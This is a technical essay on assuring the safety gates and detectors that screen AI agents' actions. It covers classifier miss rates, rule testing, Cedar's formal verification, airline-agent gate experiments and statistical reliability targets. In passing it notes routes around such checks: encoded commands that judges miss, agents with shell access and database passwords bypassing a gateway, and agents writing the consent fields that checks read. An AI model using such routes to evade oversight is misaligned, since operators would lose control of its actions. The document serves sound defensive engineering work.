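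### A stochastic detector needs a profile too

A detector's miss rate depends on the mix of harmful inputs unless m(x) is the same for all of them, though people often describe it as a property of the detector alone. Suppose a judge misses 2% of plain delete commands and 60% of encoded ones. Its miss rate is 4.9% when 5% of the commands are encoded and 19.4% when 30% are. The same change raised the rule gate's miss rate in the urn example from 5% to 30%. The judge's randomness reduces the effect of the profile here but doesn't remove it.

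Yang's results also support this, since his Claude judges missed far more of the RedCode-Exec shell commands than of his own set of harmful actions. A calculation that combines several detectors therefore needs failure probabilities for the kind of input in question, because a detector that misses 5% of inputs on average may miss a particular input every time.

### Classifiers that repeat their mistakes

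A fixed learned classifier, like a rule, always gives the same answer to the same input. If this repeatability meant that a check had no failure rate, the classifier wouldn't have one either, and much of the usual testing of such classifiers would be meaningless.

Testers routinely measure a gate's error rate on samples. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports tests of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier that Meta trained to label content as safe or unsafe. It missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the planted instructions in the AgentDojo benchmark, and it wrongly blocked 9% and 10% of harmless items, respectively. The paper attributes this to categories of harmful content carrying over only partly to violations of an agent's policy.

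A classifier's false alarm rate can also depend on where in a system it runs. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a version of Llama Guard flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked what a robot perceived and 18.39% when it checked the robot's plans.

*Parallax* (2026) reports that a system for screening agents' actions, in its strictest configuration, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A learned classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, each with a confidence of 1.00. It was trained on text from prompt-injection attacks and misclassified ordinary actions such as writing files and sending emails. A language model caused the other four, which might not recur on another run. The written rules caused none, though zero in 50 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%.

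The classifier's errors were repeatable, but nobody could have identified them by inspecting its weights. Testing revealed the pattern, and the developers then had the affected types of action bypass the classifier. The new configuration blocked none of the 50 actions.

#### Repeatability or a readable rule?

Repeatability and readability are separate properties, and a check can have either without the other:

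| | Readable rule | No readable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A regular expression that stops delete commands | A classifier with frozen weights and threshold |
| Not repeatable | A rule that stops a random 10% of payments | A language-model judge |

The rule about payments can give different verdicts on the same input, but an assessor can find its miss rate without a sample because every fraudulent payment has a 90% chance of getting through, whatever the profile. The assessor has to estimate the classifier's miss rate from a sample, even though the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input. So an assessor can work out a check's verdicts without running it only if the check is readable. Running a check more than once on the same input is worthwhile only if the check isn't repeatable.

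*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that any practical policy gives the same output over large regions of its input space. The advantage of a readable rule is that the assessor can see where these regions begin and end, so one test can stand for a whole region. A learned classifier's boundaries are unknown, so a correct verdict on one harmful message gives no assurance about a reworded version.

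A fixed classifier therefore needs a labelled random sample from the operational profile, as a language-model judge does, but it only needs to run once on each input. Its known misses can also serve as an exact reference set for later runs. If the weights, threshold and software haven't changed, every verdict should match the earlier one, except for inputs that score very close to the threshold.

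A rule with a few conditions on a payment is easy to check by eye, but one with hundreds of interacting patterns may be almost as opaque as a small classifier. Proving that a rule works also requires a precise specification. An assessor can prove that a rule stops every command containing a certain text, but not that it stops every harmful action, because nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful action.

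Daniels and Tudor give the example of an Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software delayed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. A proof that the software met its requirements would have succeeded, even though this requirement was unsafe for that landing.

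## Testing and proving a deterministic gate

The software in the Warsaw accident met its requirements, and the aircraft still overran the runway. A safety gate can fail in the same way, so it helps to split the claim "this gate is safe" into four:

1. Every relevant action reaches the gate.
2. The gate is in fact deterministic.
3. The gate's code matches its specification.
4. The specification covers the harm.

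Any one of these can be false while the other three are true. For example, a proof that the code matches the specification doesn't help an operator whose agent can reach the database by another route.

### Whether every action reaches the gate

The evidence for this claim comes mostly from how the operator has connected the agent to its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial gate that runs outside the agent's code, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and checks each request before the tool receives it. AWS says enforcement stays reliable however the agent is built, but this applies only to actions that go through the gateway. An agent that can run shell commands and has a database password can bypass it.

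Operators can test for such routes by switching the gateway off and trying to use each tool, since every attempt should fail. They can also check that every change in the database's own log has a matching "allow" in the gate's log.

A gate's code can also crash before it returns a verdict. If the gate then lets the call through, as the airline gates do, any input that causes a crash is a potential miss.

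### Whether the gate is deterministic

A gate made of ordinary code can still give varying verdicts if it reads a clock, waits for a network reply, or has two threads that update the same memory. Its verdicts can also vary if a language model supplies some of its inputs. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules make the decision, but a language model turns parts of the agent's context into the values that the rules read. The rules give the same verdict for the same values, but the whole check is still a stochastic detector if the model can produce different values from the same context.

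Reading the code for such dependencies usually gives the best evidence. The programming language can also help. According to Cedar's security documentation, its engine uses only the safe subset of Rust, which rules out data races between threads.

### A payment gate with three conditions

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a gate applies this rule to each payment:

block if (amount over limit AND payee not listed) OR account flagged

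The limit is 10,000. Each condition is either true or false, which gives eight combinations:

| Row | Amount over limit | Payee not listed | Account flagged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | allow |
| 2 | no | no | yes | block |
| 3 | no | yes | no | allow |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | block |
| 5 | yes | no | no | allow |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | block |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | block |
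| 8 | yes | yes | yes | block |

Each row is an input class, a set of inputs that the specification treats alike. Testing one payment from every row completely covers the logic of the rule but not the code, because the code may treat payments within a row differently. Suppose it stores the amount in cents as a signed 32-bit integer. The largest amount that fits is 21,474,836.47, and adding one cent turns it into a large negative number. The gate would treat that payment as under the limit and let it through.

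Exhaustive enumeration would find this fault. Trying every amount from 0.01 to 50,000,000.00 with all four settings of the other two conditions takes 20 billion tests, or less than six hours at a million tests per second. But trying every value of an input with 64 free bits would take more than half a million years at that speed. The tester also needs the right answer for every input, which requires a second, trusted version of the rule.

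#### Four tests for MC/DC

A common measure of testing is the share of the code's lines that the tests execute. A single payment executes the only line of this rule, so line coverage says almost nothing here. A stricter standard is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and give different verdicts. Four tests satisfy it for the payment gate:

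| Row | Test payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,000 to an unlisted payee, account not flagged | allow |
| 4 | 5,000 to an unlisted payee, account flagged | block |
| 5 | 15,000 to a listed payee, account not flagged | allow |
| 7 | 15,000 to an unlisted payee, account not flagged | block |

Rows 3 and 7 differ only in the amount, rows 5 and 7 only in the payee, and rows 3 and 4 only in the flag. A rule with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, so 21 may be enough for 20 conditions, while testing every combination would take 1,048,576.

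Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, note that the US aviation regulator requires MC/DC for critical aerospace software, and that it doesn't guarantee correctness. The payment gate shows why. The four tests leave four rows unchecked, and the verdict in each could be either way, so 15 wrong rules also pass. One of them is

block if payee not listed AND (amount over limit OR account flagged)

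which lets a flagged account pay any listed payee. Using row 6 instead of row 4 also satisfies MC/DC and exposes this mistake. But those four tests miss another one,

block if amount over limit AND (payee not listed OR account flagged)

which lets a flagged account make any payment up to the limit. Row 2 exposes both mistakes. With only eight rows, a tester should simply test them all.

#### Boundary values

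Daniels and Tudor note that software errors are more likely at the limits of a parameter's range. For an unlisted payee and an unflagged account, the tests around the payment limit are:

| Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 9,999.99 | allow |
| 10,000.00 | allow |
| 10,000.01 | block |

If a programmer wrote "at least the limit" instead of "over the limit", only the middle test would fail. The amount field has other boundaries, including zero, negative amounts and the largest number the code can store. For the payee list, a tester would try an empty list, the last entry, and a name that differs from a listed one only in a capital letter or a trailing space.

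#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool puts small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail at least one test.

Eight obvious mutants of the payment gate change AND to OR, change OR to AND, delete one of the three conditions, move the brackets in either of the two ways above, or replace "over" with "at least". The four tests in the MC/DC table catch six of them. They miss the rule that lets a flagged account pay listed payees, and they miss "at least" because no test uses an amount of exactly 10,000. Adding row 6 and the boundary test at 10,000.00 catches both.

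A surviving mutant points to a missing test. But mutants are variations on existing code, so a perfect mutation score doesn't reveal a condition that nobody thought of.

#### Combinatorial tests

Larger gates have too many combinations of settings to test them all. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of a few settings at a time. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include all four combinations for every pair of settings.

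Rows 1, 4, 6 and 7 cover every pair in the payment gate, but a faulty gate that blocks a payment whenever any of the three conditions holds would pass all four tests. Rows 2, 3, 5 and 8 also cover every pair, and a gate that checks only the flag would pass those. Covering pairs isn't enough because the amount and the payee affect the verdict only when the account isn't flagged, so the tests have to control all three conditions together. Combinatorial tests reliably find a fault only if the fault depends on no more settings than the tests combine.

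#### Property-based tests and fuzzing

In property-based testing, the tester states something that must hold for every input, and a tool tries to break it with thousands of random inputs. For the payment gate, three such properties are:

- The gate blocks every payment from a flagged account.
- Raising the amount never changes the verdict from "block" to "allow".
- Adding the payee to the list never changes the verdict from "allow" to "block".

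These tests don't require knowing the correct verdict for each input. The second property would expose the 32-bit fault almost at once if the tool drew amounts up to 100 million, but never if it drew amounts up to one million.

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, often steering them towards code that earlier inputs didn't reach. It mainly finds crashes, which matter most for a gate that allows the action when it crashes.

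### What one test settles

A deterministic gate always gives the same verdict for the same version, payment and starting state, so one test is enough to establish that verdict. If a stochastic detector stops a payment once, the test shows only that the probability of it letting that payment through is below 100%.

Rerunning the gate's test can only check the assumption that the gate is deterministic, and gives no further evidence that the rule is right. A thousand reruns in the same minute on the same machine check that assumption poorly. Rerunning the test after a restart, on another machine, on a different date, or with the rules in another order checks it better.

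The result holds only for the version tested, so a change to the gate requires rerunning the tests unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

If one of 1,000 harmful test payments gets through a gate, the tester should find out why, not just estimate a miss rate of 0.1% as they would for a detector. If the cause is the 32-bit integer, the gate will pass a huge range of payments every time. Until a programmer repairs the fault, the 0.1% estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep the gate running, provided the test payments were drawn at random from the operational profile. The estimate no longer applies after the repair.

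Finding a fault is also a reason to look for others nearby. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no defects, so the defects were concentrated in the rest.

### How Amazon built and checked Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for writing access rules that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed and uses for the gate in its agent gateway. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids some kind of request, and the engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The payment gate could be written in Cedar without any brackets to misplace, using one rule that permits payments and two that forbid them, one for large payments to unlisted payees and one for flagged accounts.

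Disselkoen and colleagues wrote the engine twice. Applications use the version in Rust, which has 15,693 lines. The other version is a model of 1,673 lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the model:

- If any forbid rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, the engine denies the request.
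- If the engine allows a request, some permit rule applied.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- Skipping rules that are irrelevant to a request, which the engine does for speed, doesn't change the decision.
- A rule that passes Cedar's validator, a tool that checks rules before use, never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

The proofs are 5,714 lines long, more than three times the length of the model. Working on them exposed four bugs in the validator. One would have made it run forever on certain inputs, and random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such inputs.

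#### Comparing the code with the model

The proofs apply to the model rather than the Rust code that customers depend on. To check that the two agree, the team generates random rules, data and requests, runs both versions and compares the answers. Each set of tests runs for six hours a day, usually covering millions of inputs. For parts that have no model, the team tests properties. For example, printing a rule as text and reading it back in should produce the same rule. Comparison with the model found 10 bugs, and property tests found another 11.

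A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which version is at fault. In one case, the model rejected a valid form of internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text in different units. This second disagreement exposed an ambiguity in the specification, and the team dropped the length feature because it would confuse users.

If a random test generator picks rules and data independently, most rules refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error handling. The team's generator therefore defines the kinds of data first and then generates rules to match. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it generated in a typical run were simply "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

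Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed:

| Why the tests missed them | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The generator never produced the necessary input | 3 | The engine applied the test for group membership incorrectly |
| The generator didn't produce malformed rules or data definitions | 3 | The parser crashed on certain malformed rules |
| No test used the function in question | 3 | A function for filling in rule templates crashed on invalid input |

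The group-membership bug is the most worrying for a safety gate, because access rules often depend on which group a user or resource belongs to.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, for example by reading a field that doesn't exist. A forbid rule that causes an error therefore blocks nothing, which could surprise an operator even though the engine is working as specified. The validator prevents type errors as long as requests have the expected form, but Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, also lists arithmetic overflow as a cause of errors. By Cedar's definitions, a forbid rule that adds up payments could stop working when the total becomes too large to store.

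#### Checking the rules themselves

Even a correct engine will enforce bad rules, so Torlak's tools check the rules themselves. They translate a set of rules into a logical formula, and a program called a solver searches for a request that breaks a stated property, such as that two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests. If the solver finds no counterexample, none exists, provided the solver is correct and the data include every user and resource that the rules mention.

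Torlak verified five such analyses for a service at AWS. The underlying framework took 158 person-hours to model and 505 to prove correct. Modelling and proving all five analyses then took one working day. When run on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, the analyses found possible mistakes in three, such as a rule that another rule made redundant.

*Cedar* (2024), the paper on the language's design, suggests using this kind of analysis when reorganising a set of rules. If the solver shows that the old and new sets are equivalent, the verdicts established by testing the old set also hold for the new one.

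Amazon also had an older authorization engine, written in Java. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, rewriting the engine in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, worked better than trying to prove the old code correct. Amazon's engineers compared the new engine against 10^15 production samples to check that the specification matched the system's actual behaviour. This is strong evidence that the new engine does what customers already rely on, but it can't show that the old behaviour was correct.

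Proof can be faster than manual review. Daniels and Tudor report a trial that Warwick University Manufacturing Group ran in 2018 on automotive software with 48 planted errors. Human review, a commercial tool and a formal tool from Tudor's company each found all 48. The formal tool also found one unplanted error and was 60% to 80% faster.

### A currency that the rule never mentions

Suppose the payment gate passes every test above, and a solver proves that its code is equivalent to the rule. The agent then proposes to pay 9,500 Kuwaiti dinars to an unlisted payee from an unflagged account. The gate allows the payment because 9,500 is below 10,000. A dinar is worth about three dollars, so if the limit was meant to be in dollars, the payment is nearly three times the limit.

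None of these methods finds the fault, because they all assume the rule is correct. The payment belongs in row 3 of the truth table, where the correct verdict under the rule is "allow". The MC/DC tests and the mutants come from the conditions in the rule, none of which involves a currency. A reference model would contain the same rule and return the same verdict as the code.

A tester can look for missing conditions by listing every field in a payment request and changing each one in turn. Changing the currency never changes the verdict, and somebody who knows the purpose of the limit can say whether it should. The same exercise would lead the tester to ask whether earlier payments should count, since two payments of 6,000 to the same unlisted payee both get through, although together they exceed the limit.

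Splitting payments is a problem for any gate that checks one action at a time. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar is stateless by design, which limits its use where the order or history of actions matters. *Tether* (2026) checks sequences of actions instead. A user states a property that should hold throughout, and a language model tries to prove that the written rules guarantee it for sequences of any length. Lean then checks the proof and rejects it if it is wrong. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules plus many exceptions. The properties are easier to write correctly than the rules, but the user still has to think of them.

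Labelled samples can also reveal conditions missing from a rule. For example, Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful cloud actions. This works only if the labellers judge whether an action is harmful rather than whether it breaks the rule.

#### Correct software in three accidents

Daniels and Tudor give two examples besides the Warsaw accident. In 2007, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One thrust reverser was known to be out of order, and the pilot moved only one lever into reverse. The software wouldn't deploy either reverser unless both levers were in idle or reverse, as its requirements stated. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, again as its requirements stated. They think requirements are now the weak link in avionics software.

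Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes between a checker being sound with respect to a formal rule and that rule being faithful to the original requirement. A proof can establish only the checker's soundness. An expert's approval of the rule records that somebody took responsibility for it, but doesn't prove that it is faithful.

#### When a language model writes the rule

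AWS lets customers describe a policy in ordinary language and automatically converts the description into Cedar. This makes it quicker to turn a requirement into a rule, but also easier to make a mistake without noticing.

In *AutoCedar* (2026), people approve a plan of what the policy should do, a language model proposes rules, and a verifier accepts them only if they satisfy the plan. The result matched an independently written reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. In the runs that finished, every mismatch came from an error in the plan, because the verifier had rejected rules that didn't satisfy it.

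### Gates on an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues measured whether simple gates improve an agent's results. They used a benchmark in which one language model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and another plays the customer. The agent has a written policy, but its tools don't enforce it. If the agent cancels a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any error message.

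They wrote four gates, which cover cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times:

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repetition with 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
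| The 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The 24 tasks in which no gate blocked anything | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The improvement of 12.4 percentage points in the first row has a 95% interval of 4.0 to 21.2. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate acted, as would be expected if the gates caused it. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated, and the interval for the improvement starts at 0.4 points.

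In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates completed the task in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates completed it in at most one of 16, because the cancellation gate checks the database rather than relying on the customer's claims. In another task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution.

#### How often the gates were right

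Reddy and colleagues also checked each block against the benchmark's correct solution. They tested a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they didn't include in the main set:

| Gate | Blocks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 0 |

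The baggage gate's 40 wrong blocks may come from only one or two mistakes in the rule, in which case fixing those mistakes would remove all 40. The cancellation gate's perfect record is weaker evidence than 161 independent successes would be, because many of the blocks came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. The check also counts a block as right whenever the correct solution avoids the blocked action, even if the policy permits that action. It covers only what the gates blocked, so it doesn't measure how often they allowed actions they should have blocked.

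Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. Removing it from the set of five gates lowered the success rate by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised the rate by 3 to 6 points. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

The gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

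The main limitation is that the positive result comes from a single benchmark, and Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for. They didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. Part of the improvement may also come from the explanation the agent receives after a block. The size of the improvement also depends on the choice of tasks, and it was 30 points on eight tasks chosen for this kind of failure.

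### Which rules code can decide

All the airline gates enforce rules that code can decide from a database and a proposed call, but many policies contain conditions that code can't decide. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement.

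Rhodes calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. The share of decidable conditions depends on the rules and on who does the sorting:

| Rules | Decidable | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers | 153 (66%) | A language model |
| 73 conditions from the rules of a credit agent in commercial use | 49 (67%) | The rule set's own grading method |
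| 53 whole FINRA rules | 20 (38%) | One human annotator |

The figure for whole rules is probably lower because a rule is decidable only if all its conditions are. The credit agent's figure depends on how to count 20 conditions whose grading method was "both". Rhodes counted them as needing judgement, but counting them as decidable would raise the share to 69 of 73.

#### Language models disagree about the boundary

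An operator with thousands of rules might want a language model to sort them. Rhodes tested four models from three companies on this task. He measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on obvious cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulations. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions decidable, and Llama 3.1 called 145 decidable.

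No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o called only 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulations decidable, but 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. Calling a judgement condition decidable is the dangerous error, because the system then enforces it with code and nobody reviews it. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. Among the 71 regulatory conditions on which the models newly agreed, they were right on 57.7%, while always answering "decidable" would have been right on 74.6%.

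#### Testing the check instead of asking the model

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER. Several models first nominate conditions that they all consider decidable. A model then writes a check for each condition, and the procedure accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

- It does more than hand the whole question back to a language model.
- It reads fields that the agent can't write.
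- Its verdict responds to changes in those fields.
- Its verdict stays the same when neutral wording is added around the record.

Conditions that fail go to a judge. The restriction on fields matters most for rules that look mechanical but aren't. One of the credit agent's rules forbids setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Code can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

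On the credit agent's rules, the models unanimously classified 41 conditions as decidable and were wrong about 7. COVER accepted 20 and was wrong about 3. COVER's precision was 85% (exact interval 62% to 97%) and unanimity's was 83%, so the experiment doesn't show that COVER is more precise. It makes fewer dangerous errors mainly because it accepts fewer conditions. A check can also pass all four tests and still be incomplete. For one of the agent's obligations, the accepted check covered only one of three parts.

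The evidence has other limits. COVER's evaluation used 36 artificial records, and a language model produced most of the reference labels for the regulations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so newer models may be better at telling decidable conditions from those that need judgement. Rhodes added one model trained to reason before answering. It wrongly called 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions decidable, more than any of the other four. But it had only 14 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

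## What tests without a failure can show

Testers use boundary values, mutants and solvers to look for faults where the code or their experience suggests them. An operator can't tell from the results how often a gate will fail in use, because testers choose the inputs to expose mistakes, not to match how often each input occurs.

Statistical testing measures how often a program fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define it as testing with random cases that are as likely to occur in the test as in actual use. They add that such tests tend to find first the faults that cause the most failures. The conditions of the urn model apply here too. EDF Energy (2024), which runs nuclear power stations in Britain, points out that detecting every failure requires an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output was right.

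### How many demands a claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs about 3/p failure-free demands. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p. The same arithmetic applies to a detector that missed nothing.

Annex D in part 7 of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses these two figures. The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. In the chart that the manufacturer PR electronics publishes, each level covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities, from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 for SIL 1 and from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. A claim for a level therefore needs a failure probability below the upper end of its range:

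| Level | Failure probability below | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Published copies of the annex's table don't all pair these counts with the same levels, so it is safer to calculate the counts. Using the lower end of each range instead of the upper end multiplies the required number of demands by ten. Littlewood and Strigini also object that the standard's table gives two-sided intervals, although users only need an upper bound on the failure probability.

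For software that runs continuously, the evidence is measured in hours of operation instead of number of demands. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. The required rate is below one failure in 10 million hours, so 46 million failure-free hours would be enough for 99% confidence. They reject this argument because each run from start-up to shut-down is a single trial, and its exact inputs will probably never recur in the new application.

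They also point out that the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the reliability of software. It sets a reliability target for the whole safety function and recommends development methods for the software in it. They know of very few cases where anyone has shown an assessor that the software met the target.

### The Sizewell B test

One such case is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, runs on software, but its secondary system doesn't use computers. In 1991, the government told Parliament that the nuclear regulator would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

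The original target for the primary system was a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulator accepted the software based on the quality of its development and an extensive analysis of its code.

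The statistical test was separate from the licensing. Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe it in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The utility had a simulator that could produce an emergency's sensor readings. For each demand, the testers drew at random a type of emergency, such as a broken pipe that loses coolant, and then details such as the size and position of the break. The plan required 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. Bishop and colleagues report that the test supported the target of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

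The same 5,000 demands would have given only 39% confidence in the original target of 1 in 10,000. Relaxing the target therefore made a convincing test practical.

A similar test of a safety gate would take very little computing time, because a rule-based gate can check thousands of actions in seconds. The demands are harder to obtain. Engineers know roughly which pipes can break and how the sensors would respond, but nobody has a comparable model of the harmful actions that AI agents will propose. Yang's collection has 560 harmful actions, so even if a gate stopped all of them, the result would only support a miss rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, and only for that mix of actions.

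### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Civil aircraft have a much stricter requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, don't consider this number absurd. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the many systems on board.

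Showing by testing alone that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years, for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, it would take about 525,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the time for 95% confidence to about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

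#### Repairing faults along the way

Reliability growth models are meant to shorten the test. The tester repairs each fault as it appears, and the model predicts the failure rate from the lengthening intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to published data on six programs. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

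Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so each repair removes less risk than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

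#### When demands are rare

Butler and Finelli acknowledge one exception, a system that receives an input only once a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing such a system to their target would take about 16 days. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs per second. A safety gate may be closer to the exception. If one harmful action arrived per hour, a limit of 10^-9 misses per hour would require 3 billion tests, or 35 days of testing at a thousandth of a second each.

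But testers would also need 3 billion realistic harmful actions and a trustworthy verdict on each. Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that computers have become fast enough for very long simulated tests, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then limit the claim. They deny ever having set a numerical limit for all software. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much suitable evidence they can gather.

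### An even chance of lasting as long again

To calculate how likely the program is to run without failure for its next year in service, an assessor needs a prior, because a confidence bound doesn't give that probability. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test result.

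Suppose the assessor considers every failure rate λ from zero upwards equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution has density t₀ · e^(−λ · t₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λ · t), and averaging this over the updated distribution gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is one half if t equals t₀. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that an assessor who starts with this kind of ignorance about the failure rate must see 10^9 hours without a failure to have an even chance of another 10^9.

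For a program that acts on demand, the corresponding prior makes every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n failure-free demands, the chance that the next m are also failure-free is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With this prior, 3,000 failure-free demands give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, but only a 50% chance of another 3,000 without a failure. The chance is 91% for the next 300 and 99% for the next 30.

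The result depends on the prior, which is strange for software that competent people have written and debugged. It implies a 50% chance that the program fails on more than half of all demands, and only a 0.1% chance that it meets the Sizewell B target. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula has a parameter a that shifts belief towards lower or higher failure rates. The even chance of running for an equal period without failure comes from a = 1. That chance is about 71% with a = ½ and 25% with a = 2.

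Changing *a* doesn't make it practical to demonstrate the very strict targets by testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in that even chance before the test starts.

### The chance that a gate has no fault

All these priors assign zero probability to the program never failing. That may be realistic for an aircraft's flight software, but a gate with three conditions could well have no faults. An assessor can then ask how likely the gate is to be fault-free, instead of estimating a failure rate.

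Suppose an assessor gives a probability f that the gate has no fault, and assumes that a faulty gate would fail on a share q of demands. A gate without a fault passes n tests with certainty, and a faulty one does so with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the gate has no fault after n failure-free demands is

f / (f + (1 − f) · (1 − q)^n)

With f = 0.5, q = 0.001 and n = 3,000, a faulty gate would pass all 3,000 tests with probability 0.999^3000, or about 0.050. The probability of no fault therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 · 0.050), or about 0.95.

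The answer depends heavily on q:

| A faulty gate fails on | No fault, after 3,000 demands | No fault, after 30,000 demands | Failure on the next demand, after 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | practically zero |
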